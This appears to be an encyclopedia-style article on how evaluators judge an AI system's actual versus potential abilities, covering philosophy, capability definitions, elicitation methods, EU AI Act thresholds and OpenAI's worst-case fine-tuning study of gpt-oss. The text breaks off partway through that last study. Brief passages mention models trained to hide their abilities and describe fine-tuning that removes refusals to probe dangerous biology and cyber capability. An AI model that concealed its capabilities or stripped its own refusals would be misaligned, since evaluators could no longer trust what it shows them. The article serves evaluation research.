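# Potential cognitive abilities in artificial agents: assessing what a system could become

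## What "actual" and "potential" ability mean

An artificial agent's actual abilities are what it does reliably now, under stated test conditions. Its potential abilities are those it lacks now but could acquire, and researchers describe them by how likely the agent is to acquire them and how quickly. Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction since Aristotle, and clinical psychologists were using one by the 1950s. The founding text on potential abilities in machines is *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013), by the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Dowe.

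Suppose engineers give a language model 100 questions on Latin grammar. The model answers 30% correctly when they simply ask the questions, and 55% when they put a few worked examples into the prompt. After they train it further on several thousand solved exercises, it scores 80%. They project from the record of earlier models in the same line that its successor will reach 95%. The difficulty is deciding which of these figures, if any, describes this model's ability at Latin grammar.

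Five evaluators who agree on every measurement can still give different answers because they disagree about what counts. One who counts only present performance will report 30%. One who wants the most that the existing model can do will report 55%, or possibly 80%, depending on whether the exercises brought out an existing ability or taught the model a new one. One who projects the whole line of systems forward will report 95%, a figure for a model nobody has built. An evaluator who takes potential to be the chance of acquiring an ability over time can't use any of these four figures, and needs the probability that the model would reach some level, say 80%, within a set amount of time and training, across the environments it might be in. An evaluator who takes potential to be how efficiently a system learns cares more about the size of the gain than the level reached, and compares the 50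 points gained with the exercises it took to gain them.

### The working vocabulary

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as the Latin exercises. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its responses. Worked examples in a prompt do not change the weights, so once the engineers delete the examples, they have the same model as before.

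A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A searchable Latin dictionary would be part of one. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, sampling (drawing several answers to one question) or light training to bring out what a system can already do. Elicited ability is the best performance that a stated amount of elicitation can draw from an existing system. This definition is vague about what counts as "light training". Fine-tuning on fifty exercises is the same operation as fine-tuning on fifty thousand, and there is no clear point at which it stops being light, so the 80% in the invented case could go in either column.

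The development budget is the time, data, computation and human effort that an evaluator allows for acquiring an ability. The claim "It could learn Latin grammar" means very little without a stated budget, which could be an afternoon of training or a year of work by a team of Latinists. Development also depends on surroundings. An environment distribution is the set of surroundings a system might develop in, with a probability for each. A system's developmental trajectory is the course of its abilities over time, training or experience. The invented model's trajectory runs from 30% to 80%. The 55% is not part of that trajectory because the worked examples did not change the model, and the 95% belongs to a different system.

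### Abilities as dispositions

The 30% score shows only that the model got 30 questions right on one occasion. If we call this its ability, we are also claiming something about how it would do on other questions of the same kind, next week, under the same conditions. Philosophers call properties of this sort dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them with fragility and solubility: a fragile thing is disposed to break when struck, and a soluble thing to dissolve when placed in water. A sugar lump is soluble even while it sits in a dry cupboard. Abilities resemble dispositions in many respects, and the traditional analysis of ability has the same conditional form. On that analysis, a swimmer can swim 200 metres if she would do so on trying.

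Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complained that researchers had built a field of model evaluation without asking what it means to say that a model can do something. Their own definition is also a conditional: a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", in a technical sense of trying that does not require a mind.

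*Are Abilities Dispositions?* places the dispute over this conditional analysis in the debate about free will. Some philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism argue that people can act otherwise even in a deterministic world, because this ability is only a matter of what they would have done had things been different. Their opponents tend to reject the conditional analysis altogether. A standard counterexample is a patient in a coma. She would perhaps raise her arm if she tried, but she cannot try, and few people would say she is able to raise it. This matters for machines because a conditional account of ability can only be as clear as its account of trying. The counterexample does not support the idea that an ability is simply a record of past scores.

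Recent technical work on language models builds the conditions into the definition. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, defines a capability as a probability of success under a condition that the evaluator imposes:

$$Cap(X;a) = P(X=1 \mid do(A=a))$$

Here X is the task, with X = 1 for success, and A is the state of the prerequisites, the smaller tasks on which X depends. The "do" means that the evaluator sets this state rather than just observing it. For instance, parsing a Latin sentence depends on finding the verb. Letting the model find the verb itself measures its natural capability, giving it the right verb measures its intrinsic capability, and giving it a wrong verb measures its resilience. The same unaltered model therefore has three values on one task, and "actual ability" refers to one of them only if the evaluator specifies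 the test conditions.

A single score can also hide whether a model succeeds reliably or by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of solving them within a limit on computation. A task is out of reach if that probability is practically zero, reliably solved if it is above a chosen threshold, and at the frontier of the model's learning if it is in between. Suppose one version of the Latin model, Version A, always answers the same 30 questions correctly and no others, while Version B has a 30% chance on every question. Both average 30%. If a scaffold makes five independent attempts at each question and picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, Version A still scores 30%. Version B fails a question only if all five attempts fail, so its expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

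For this reason, some researchers do not treat a score as a direct measure of ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, since a single failure may come from ambiguous wording, unstable generation or a fault in the program that reads the answers. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues build statistical models of how the features of each task combine with a system's capabilities to produce success or failure, and then infer the capabilities from the results. They tested this method on 68 real contestants in the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition for artificial agents, and on 30 synthetic agents given a battery of tests of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still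 exists. The method estimates the capabilities underlying the scores, but only those the agents already have.

Every claim about ability, actual or potential, is a claim that a given system, after certain kinds of changes, would succeed at a given task with a given probability under given conditions. If the evaluator allows no changes, the claim is about actual ability. If the evaluator allows prompts, tools and a little training, it is about elicited ability. If the evaluator also allows substantial training or long experience, within a development budget, it is about potential ability. The line between actual and potential ability therefore depends on which changes the evaluator allows. Hernández-Orallo (2017) makes the underlying point in *Cognitive Development and Potential* when he writes, "Every ability is a potential." He is interested in the further complication that abilities themselves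 develop.

The notion of potential is only useful if the allowed changes are limited. A universal machine can imitate any other machine when given the right program, and an ordinary computer with enough memory comes close. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues observe in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that a machine able to emulate another can acquire all the other's properties, including intelligence. Without a limit on changes, an office computer is therefore potentially as good at Latin as the best program anyone will ever write. The paper distinguishes a machine that someone programs to behave like another from one that learns to do so. A development budget that counts human effort captures much of this difference, because the programmer supplies most of the effort in the first case.

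### Aristotle's child and grammarian

Aristotle distinguishes two meanings of "can" in *On the Soul* by contrasting two potential knowers of grammar. A child is one because human beings can learn grammar. A trained grammarian who is silent or asleep is one because he has learned it and can use it whenever he likes, provided nothing prevents him. Both differ from someone who is using that knowledge to recognise a particular letter as an A. The child has to be changed by teaching to become a grammarian, while the grammarian need only start using what he has learned.

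In modern terms, the silent grammarian has the ability but is not exercising it, like a language model between prompts. The child has only the potential. The invented Latin model fits neither case clearly. At 55% with worked examples, it looks like a grammarian who needed a reminder, but its rise to 80% after several thousand exercises could reflect either new learning or an ability it already had.

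In the *Metaphysics*, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite, Aristotle argues against the Megarians, philosophers who held that a thing has a power only while exercising it. On their view, a builder loses the art of building when he puts down his tools. Aristotle asks how the builder then regains it so quickly when he picks them up again. Almost no evaluator holds the Megarian view, since even the strictest assumes that a test result holds for some time after the test. Aristotle also thinks that something has the potential to become a result only when it is near enough to that result. Earth, for example, is not yet potentially a statue, because it must first turn into bronze. This restricts the permitted changes, though Aristotle states no budget for them.

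### Turing, Mahrer and the machine kingdom

The best-known version of this idea for machines is in Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. Towards the end, Turing suggests that programmers write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to simulate an adult mind. He divides the problem into the initial state of the mind, its education and its other experience, and supposes that teaching the machine might take about as much work as teaching a human child. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. On its first day, such a machine would do badly on any test of adult knowledge, and its whole value would lie in what it could become. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that although Turing regarded learning as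 inherent to intelligence, his test is not especially good at detecting whether a machine can learn during the test.

In clinical psychology, Alvin Mahrer published an article in 1958 that approached "potential intelligence" through learning theory. A patient's low score may be partly due to illness or poor schooling, and a psychologist planning treatment wants to know what the patient could do in better circumstances. T. R. Thorp and Mahrer published a paper on predicting potential intelligence in 1959. V. L. Little and K. G. Bailey asked in the title of a short 1972 article whether the thing in question was potential intelligence or "intelligence test potential". The same doubt applies to machines, since several thousand exercises that closely resemble the test may raise the Latin model's score to 80% without making it much better at Latin.

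Hernández-Orallo and Dowe begin by observing that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become. "Usually" is perhaps too strong, since a driving examiner cares how the candidate drives today, but it fits a school choosing pupils or a farmer choosing a puppy. Many abilities appear only at a certain stage of development, and surroundings, training or education can speed up or spoil that development. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe see no reason in principle to treat machines differently. They describe potential by how likely a system is to attain an ability and how quickly it would do so. A system can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, one system may be sure to master Latin in ten years, while another has an even chance of mastering it within a week. They define potential formally for several kinds of machine, continuing work they began the year before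 in a technical report, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (Hernandez-Orallo and Dowe, 2012).

In the 2017 chapter, Hernández-Orallo grants that a test can reasonably treat its subject as static, because a description of abilities should capture how the subject behaves in general, not in a passing state. But he calls it short-sighted to suppose that the subject will never change.

### What can happen after a test

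A machine's abilities can change abruptly. A school that examines a pupil in June can expect much the same pupil in July, but a company that tests the Latin model in June can fine-tune it over a weekend, and so can anyone who downloads the weights if the company has released them. Someone could also leave the model unchanged and place it inside a scaffold with a dictionary and five attempts per question. The June score would then describe only one component of the system in use.

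Artificial agents can gain an ability by being copied, whereas each child in Aristotle's example has to learn grammar afresh, however many people already know it. Once one copy of a model has acquired an ability through fine-tuning, its owner can duplicate the altered weights, and every duplicate has the ability without further training. Developing the first copy may be expensive, but each additional copy costs only the storage and a machine to run it on.

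How much of this an evaluator should consider depends partly on what the result is for. A publisher that wants to check Latin exercises with one frozen version of the model, using fixed prompts and no tools, has good reason to ask about the 30% and little reason to ask about the rest. A regulator deciding whether to let a company release the weights publicly cannot assume that the model will stay as it was when tested.

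## The view that only present performance should be judged

On the view that evaluators should judge only present performance, a test result should record what a system does now, under stated conditions, and nobody should raise or lower it because of what the system might become. A publisher that plans to use one frozen model needs only that model's present score, and proponents of this view apply the same standard to every other purpose.

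The case for this view is that claims about present performance are easier to check than claims about potential. If an evaluator reports that the Latin model answered 30 of 100 questions correctly, a rival can put the same questions to the same model with the same prompt. If the rival counts only 22 correct answers, then someone has made a mistake or the model is unstable, and they can find out which. The claim that the model could learn Latin grammar is harder to test. Suppose the rival trains the model on 5,000 exercises and it still scores 30%. A defender can reply that the exercises were badly chosen. When better exercises also fail, the defender can blame their order, their number, or the settings of the training program. Any of these explanations might be true, so no failure ever has to count against the claim.

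Stating a development budget removes this problem, because a claim such as "at least 80% after these 5,000 exercises, in this order" can turn out to be false. But an evaluator who cares only about present performance can carry out the training and test the result. The 80% then describes the trained model's present performance, and the word "potential" adds nothing. A claim about potential therefore seems to be either untestable or replaceable by an ordinary test. This argument is good when the evaluator can afford the training, but weaker when the training would cost too much or when other people will do it later by methods the evaluator has not thought of.

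Another argument for this view is fairness. If a regulator rejects a model because of its score, the company can dispute the questions, the prompt or the marking, but it has no comparable result to dispute if the regulator rejects the model because of what it might learn.

### What a task score supports

Judging present performance is already the normal practice in AI research. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, called its usual form task-oriented evaluation. The evaluator chooses a set of problems and a measure of how well a system does on each. Because systems and measurements both vary from one run to the next, the evaluator usually works with the expected result. The most familiar summary is an average that gives more weight to the problems that come up more often:

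$$\text{average score} = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + \dots + p_n r_n$$

Here p₁ is the probability that the first problem comes up, r₁ is the system's expected result on it, and so on for all n problems. An evaluator can also report the worst or best expected result among the problems.

Suppose the Latin test contains three types of problem. Half of the questions concern noun endings, and the model gets 48% of them right. Another 30% concern verb forms, where it gets 20% right, and the remaining 20% concern sentence structure, where it gets none right. Its average is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0, or 30%. If the publisher's exercise book is four-fifths noun endings and one-fifth verb forms, the same model would average about 42% on it. We can therefore use the 30% score to predict how the model would do on further questions from the same mix under the same conditions, but we can infer very little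 from it about the model's Latin in general.

Hernández-Orallo accepted this limit, writing that "we measure performance, and not intelligence". He thought it fair to say that such tests evaluate the researchers, since they build so much knowledge of the task into the system. On this reading, Garry Kasparov lost to the team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Hernández-Orallo also warned that researchers sometimes choose the problems on which they test their own method, so what looks like an average can be a best case.

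In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, John Burden (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, considers scores of this kind inadequate for judging safety. He points out that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but both may be poor if the questions were very easy. Two systems that both score 99% may also differ greatly if the test was too easy to separate them. Burden would rather infer the capabilities that produce the scores. For a system that solves mazes, one such capability is the largest maze it can reliably solve. This measure should stay the same if the evaluator adds a hundred easy mazes to the test.

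This criticism does little damage to the view, because an evaluator can report the largest maze a system can manage now without guessing what size it will manage next year. Burden's argument that evaluation is for prediction poses a bigger problem. Anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is predicting that it will do acceptably well on future tasks, much as a university uses an entrance test to predict how applicants will do as students. An evaluator who judges only present performance is therefore also making predictions. These are modest predictions about the same system and similar tasks, and the evaluator can check them by running more tests.

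Judging only present performance suits some systems better than others. Hernández-Orallo recommended task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and testing abilities for general ones, by which he meant what a system can do or learn to do. The buyer of a chess program can learn most of what he needs to know from its present score, but such a score is less informative for a language model that he may use for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

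### The dispute over "potential intelligence"

The history of human testing gives the view some support. If a pupil had a poor arithmetic teacher, a low score fairly records his present arithmetic but may not predict well how he would progress under a good teacher. Psychologists who wrote about potential intelligence in the 1950s wanted to estimate that progress. In a one-page note subtitled "A question of empirical validity," Little and Bailey asked in 1972 whether "potential intelligence" was only a property of the test.

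Whether a rating of potential describes something about a pupil is an empirical question. Two pupils may have equal test scores while one has a higher rating for potential. If the rating describes something about him, he should usually gain more than the other from good teaching, in his schoolwork as well as on the test. If he gains only on the test, the rating has measured how much a test score can rise. The same check would work for machines. An evaluator could rate several models for their potential at Latin, give them all the same exercises, and see whether the highly rated models improve more on texts very different from the exercises.

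A rise in a model's score after training is weak evidence that an earlier rating of its potential measured anything, because further training on a subject usually raises a model's score in that subject. The psychologist David McClelland (1973) made a similar point in a sceptical review of the evidence for intelligence and aptitude tests. He noted that David Wechsler had at first validated his intelligence test by showing that people with brain damage did worse on it. But people with brain damage do worse on almost any test, so this result could hardly show that Wechsler's test measured something distinctive.

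The word "potential" can also mislead. According to Linn (1989), in *Intelligence*, popular definitions of intelligence refer to a person's capacity and so add a "surplus meaning", that intelligence is inherited and cannot change. Readers then expect far more from a score than the test can support. They could make a similar mistake about machines by taking "potential" to mean a fixed ceiling inside the system, when the evaluator has only estimated the effect of one kind of training.

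Potential may still be measurable, but a rating of it needs evidence beyond a plausible name. The warning also applies in part to those who judge present performance, because McClelland's doubts were about ordinary intelligence tests. An evaluator who goes from "30 questions out of 100" to "weak at Latin" has also made an inference that needs support.

### Systems that change after the test

The main objection to this view comes from Hernández-Orallo, who calls it short-sighted to treat test subjects as unchanging. If a subject's abilities change, a description of them goes out of date, as a record of its emotional state would, though more slowly.

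Judging only present performance also loses information. Suppose two models both score 30%, and a weekend of training takes one to 80% and the other to 35%. Both would get the same mark in a report on present performance, but a buyer who intends to train the model would pay a good deal to know the difference beforehand. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider potential more informative to measure for this sort of reason, though they concede that it is also more challenging.

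Defenders of the view can reply that evaluators should test a system again whenever it changes. Each result then still records something observed, and a series of results shows how the system develops without anyone having to guess. This is a sensible policy for a model that one company controls, but evaluators need to hear about each change and produce results while somebody can still act on them. They also need to decide which changes count, because users alter prompts every day and nobody can repeat a full set of tests each time.

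### The European threshold for modified models

European Union law has a numerical test for which changes count. The AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, and a company that modifies another's model may become a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties and measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it and reduce the risks.

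According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the underlying standard is a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assesses this case by case and generally presumes such a change above the one-third threshold. It deliberately set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would create no new duties. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

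Suppose the developer of the invented Latin model trained it on 3 trillion words, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold would be one-third of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model of fixed size, training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so a modifier would reach the threshold after about 1 trillion words. If the engineers fine-tune the model on 5,000 exercises of 200 words each, they use 1 million words and about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is one-millionth of the threshold. Going through the exercises ten times would bring the total to one hundred-thousandth. Yet training on this scale took the model from 30% to 80%.

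PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that alternative thresholds apply when a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original developer used. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as one-third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. Assuming the Latin model has no systemic-risk status, its alternative threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. This is about one-thirtieth of the 10²⁴ FLOP that would apply if the modifier knew the true figure, but still more than 30,000 times the computation that the exercises took.

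Even a modifier who crossed the threshold with the Latin model would not have to test it again. They would only have to document the modification, including the new training data. By contrast, a modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, as the Future of Life Institute explains. The threshold therefore determines who is responsible for a modified model, but crossing it leads to a new evaluation only if the model has systemic risk.

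A threshold in training computation also misses every improvement that involves no training, such as a better prompt, a scaffold that gives the model a Latin dictionary, or the five attempts that took Version B of the Latin model from 30% to about 83%. The threshold can also raise false alarms, since a company could train a model on a trillion words that teach it almost nothing.

The European Commission describes training computation as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose this measure because it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily, and it may take benchmarks into account later. It also lets evidence about what a model can do override the number. In one of its examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can only transcribe speech. The model exceeds the 10²³ threshold but does not count as general-purpose because its range of tasks is so narrow.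 An evaluator who cares about present performance could accept using computation to choose which models to examine more closely, as long as their performance determines how they are classified.

### Repeat tests and safety margins

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. A summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, describes lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, including after release, and a full risk assessment just before the model goes on the market. Another law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the longest interval between risk assessments as twelve months, or less if the adequacy of the company's safety framework is in doubt.

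Testing on a fixed schedule can catch improvements that a computation threshold misses, because the next test will include any new scaffold, however little training it needed. But it may catch these improvements late. If a company makes a full assessment in June and users build a much better scaffold in July, the June result could go uncorrected for eleven months, unless one of the lighter evaluations picks up the difference.

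The code also limits what a company can do with a result. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on the model's capabilities, so that they cannot relax their standards when a release is due. Under the commitments that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories use such criteria to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using the model. They must also leave a safety margin, which Gilbert + Tobin says has to allow for gaps in the evaluations and for the chance that someone gets round the safeguards.

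Improvement after the test can also use up a safety margin. Suppose a company will not release a model that can score 60% or more on a test of some dangerous skill, and its new model scores 50%. The company thinks the test may understate the model's ability by 5 points, which would put it at 55%, still under the limit. But if users can add another 15 points with tools and prompts before the next test, the model may reach 70% while its latest official score is still 50%. To be safe for the whole period, the company would have to refuse to release any model that scores 40% or more.

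The company can estimate the 5 points by studying its test. The 15 points are an estimate of what the model could come to do within a given time and with a given amount of effort, which is the kind of claim the view was meant to keep out of evaluation. The evaluator can leave this estimate out of the test report, but whoever decides on the release still needs it.

Testing more often reduces the problem. If the 15 points arrived evenly over a year, a company that tested every month would need a margin of only 1.25 points. But one good scaffold could add all 15 in an afternoon. And if the company publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies after a later test, so the margin has to cover whatever users add for as long as the copies remain in use.

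## The view that a test should draw out the most a system can already do

A company that fears users will raise its model's score by 15 points with tools and prompts could look for those gains itself before it publishes the score. If a test should draw out the most a system can already do, this search is part of the test. Someone who holds this view will say that the Latin model could score 55% all along, because the worked examples didn't change its weights, and that it scored 30% because the prompt was poor.

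Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the way that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A base model may fail the same test because it can't answer in the required format. An evaluator can still detect the competence if the model gives the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. The opposite mistake of inferring a capacity from a single success is also common, as people are quick to see human-like abilities in a model's output.

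### A conditional account of capability

Harding and Sharadin think that most machine learning researchers work with a definition on which a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds. This definition lets an evaluator cheat by choosing conditions that are too good. For example, if engineers paste the answer key to a Latin test into the prompt, the model can copy out 100 correct answers, but nobody would conclude that it knows Latin.

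Their requirement that the model "try" is meant to exclude such cases. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct, but it has not added the numbers. Their full account is that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where its output is best explained as directed at the task. The background conditions are everything around the trained network, including the prompt, the sampling method and any tools.

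To find out whether a model is trying to add, the evaluator varies the question. Replacing 23 with 24 in "23 + 34" should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to print 57 fails this check because it also prints 57 for 24 + 34. The evaluator discards the answers that fail, counts the successes among the rest, and repeats the procedure under several sets of conditions. Reliable success under any one set is enough to establish the ability.

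Companies often train models on human ratings of their answers so that they will decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually changes how often a model tries a task but has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries, so a refusal is poor evidence of inability. They admit that their account has difficulty with a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try. We might want to say that this model has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is the same problem as the coma patient, and they suggest fixing it by requiring that the model have a reasonable probability of taking the first step towards the task.

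The account also changes how evaluators should compare models. Giving every model the same prompt may be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model and handicap another. Harding and Sharadin would instead compare each model's best performance, as long as the model is really attempting the task.

One weakness of the account is that failure is much weaker evidence than success. One good prompt can show that a model has an ability, but however many prompts fail, a better one might work, and somebody may even have trained the model to hide what it can do. An evaluator can therefore conclude only that the model did not do something with the methods tried, not that it cannot do it. The check for whether a model is trying is also limited in tasks like translation, where almost any change to the wording changes the task, so there may be no harmless rewording to test.

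*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a definition of capability that doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. On this definition, a model can add if it contains a circuit that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. Researchers have traced circuits for some specific abilities, but an evaluator would hardly know what circuit to look for with something as broad as Latin grammar, and evaluators have mostly continued to test behaviour. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), for instance, cites the "if it tried" definition and pairs it with the distinction between competence and performance.

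### When a model succeeds only after fine-tuning

The Latin model reaches 80% only after the engineers train it on several thousand exercises. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so they hold that fine-tuning produces a second model and that, strictly speaking, the 80% is the second model's score. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights.

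They do accept the 80% as indirect evidence about the original model. If a model can learn a task with very little computation relative to its original training, it probably had the ability already, and the amount needed might even measure how difficult the ability is to elicit. The exercises took about one three-millionth of the computation of the original training, so by this reasoning the model very likely knew most of its Latin grammar beforehand.

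But training that takes little computation can also add things a model could not have known. The engineers could teach the same model last week's lottery numbers with even less. To infer that the model already had an ability, the evaluator has to show that the improvement goes beyond the contents of the exercises. If the engineers train the model only on noun endings and its score on verbs also rises, the exercises probably did more than supply answers. Even then, the model might have learned something general from the nouns.

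### From prompts to new weights

Evaluators can draw out an ability in several ways, some of which alter the system much more than others. Prompting alters it least. A base model asked for the ablative of *mensa* may treat the question as a line from a textbook and continue with more questions. A few solved examples show it which task to attempt. On Harding and Sharadin's reading, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, instead raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

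Repeated sampling also leaves the weights alone. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for a model's chance of being right in one attempt and "capability" for its chance of being right at least once in several. The calculation is the one used earlier for Version B of the Latin model, here for k independent attempts that each have a chance p of success:

$$p_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

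A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Without some limit, nearly any system would pass. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that prints random pieces of text, which would eventually produce a perfect Latin translation. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* therefore counts a question as within a model's range only if the model's chance of answering it correctly in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, usually between 0.1% and 1%.

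A system that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to do the task. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 128 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run each piece of code to see whether it works, but a pupil who knows no Latin can't choose among twenty translations. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the two situations by reporting a ceiling, the share of tasks a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share it solves every time. In an invented example, a model makes four attempts at each of ten tasks and solves nine at least once but none every time, so its ceiling is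 90% and its floor is 0%. A regulator worried about misuse would care about the ceiling, while a publisher who prints the model's first answer needs the floor.

Scaffolds change the system more, because they add new parts. Voyager, a scaffold that lets GPT-4 play the computer game Minecraft, keeps a library of the programs the model writes for simple actions and reuses them in more complicated ones. The model's weights do not change as this library grows. Harding and Sharadin treat simple scaffolding as a background condition, but they think a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. They do not say how complex it must be, and a searchable Latin dictionary could reasonably count as a background condition or as part of a new model.

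Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Engineers can use it to stop a model from refusing requests, to teach it to use a tool, or to improve it at a subject. Of these very different uses, removing refusals is the best justified when an evaluator only wants to know what the model can already do.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These methods are difficult to compare when one raises a maths score by 10 points and another raises a reading score by 10 points. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the method.

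To calculate the compute-equivalent gain for the Latin model, the engineers start with its score without examples, 30%, and its training computation, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They then measure its score with worked examples, 55%. They use results from larger models in the same family to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that scores 55% without examples. If the estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, dividing it by 3 × 10²⁴ gives a gain of 5. This means the examples raise the Latin score as much as training with five times the computation would, not that they make the model five times better at Latin. The extra training would probably also improve the model at many other subjects.

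A real case is Toolformer, a fairly small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that its original training took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much, roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but Toolformer beat it on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain there was about 1.

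Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for over a dozen methods, some of which appear below. The one-time computation is the amount used for any extra training, as a share of the original training. The running computation is the amount needed to answer a question, compared with the plain model.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
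| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on a set of maths word problems | None | Up to 10 times |
| 100 attempts, with a trained model choosing the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | From 1 to over 20, depending on the task | About 0.1% | No increase |

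A handful of examples in a prompt sometimes helped as much as fine-tuning, so a method that changes the system more does not necessarily help more. The methods differ more in the computation they need. Toolformer needed training only once, while the scaffold needed about 80 times the computation for every problem.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. When they looked at somewhat newer models, they found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting. The systems in the table date from 2020 to 2023, and developers have since trained many models to reason at length and use tools by default, so these figures are not a reliable guide to models released in 2026. The unit is also undefined when a scaffold makes a new kind of task possible. For example, no amount of training computation would let a language model play Minecraft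 without a connection to the game.

Even if the figures only describe past systems, they are relevant to the European Union's one-third threshold for modified models. Toolformer's fine-tuning used a few hundred times less computation than such a threshold would allow, yet on some tasks it improved performance as much as a twentyfold increase in training would. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety margin for improvements of this kind.

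### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI classes a model's dangerous capability in biology as "High" if the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It found that the larger model, in its default form, was below the "High" level in all three areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

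A model's default form is a poor guide to its risk when users can retrain it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore examines whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to answer both questions by doing the training themselves. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, first to stop the model refusing and then to train versions for biology, with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, with a computer terminal. OpenAI did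 not release these versions.

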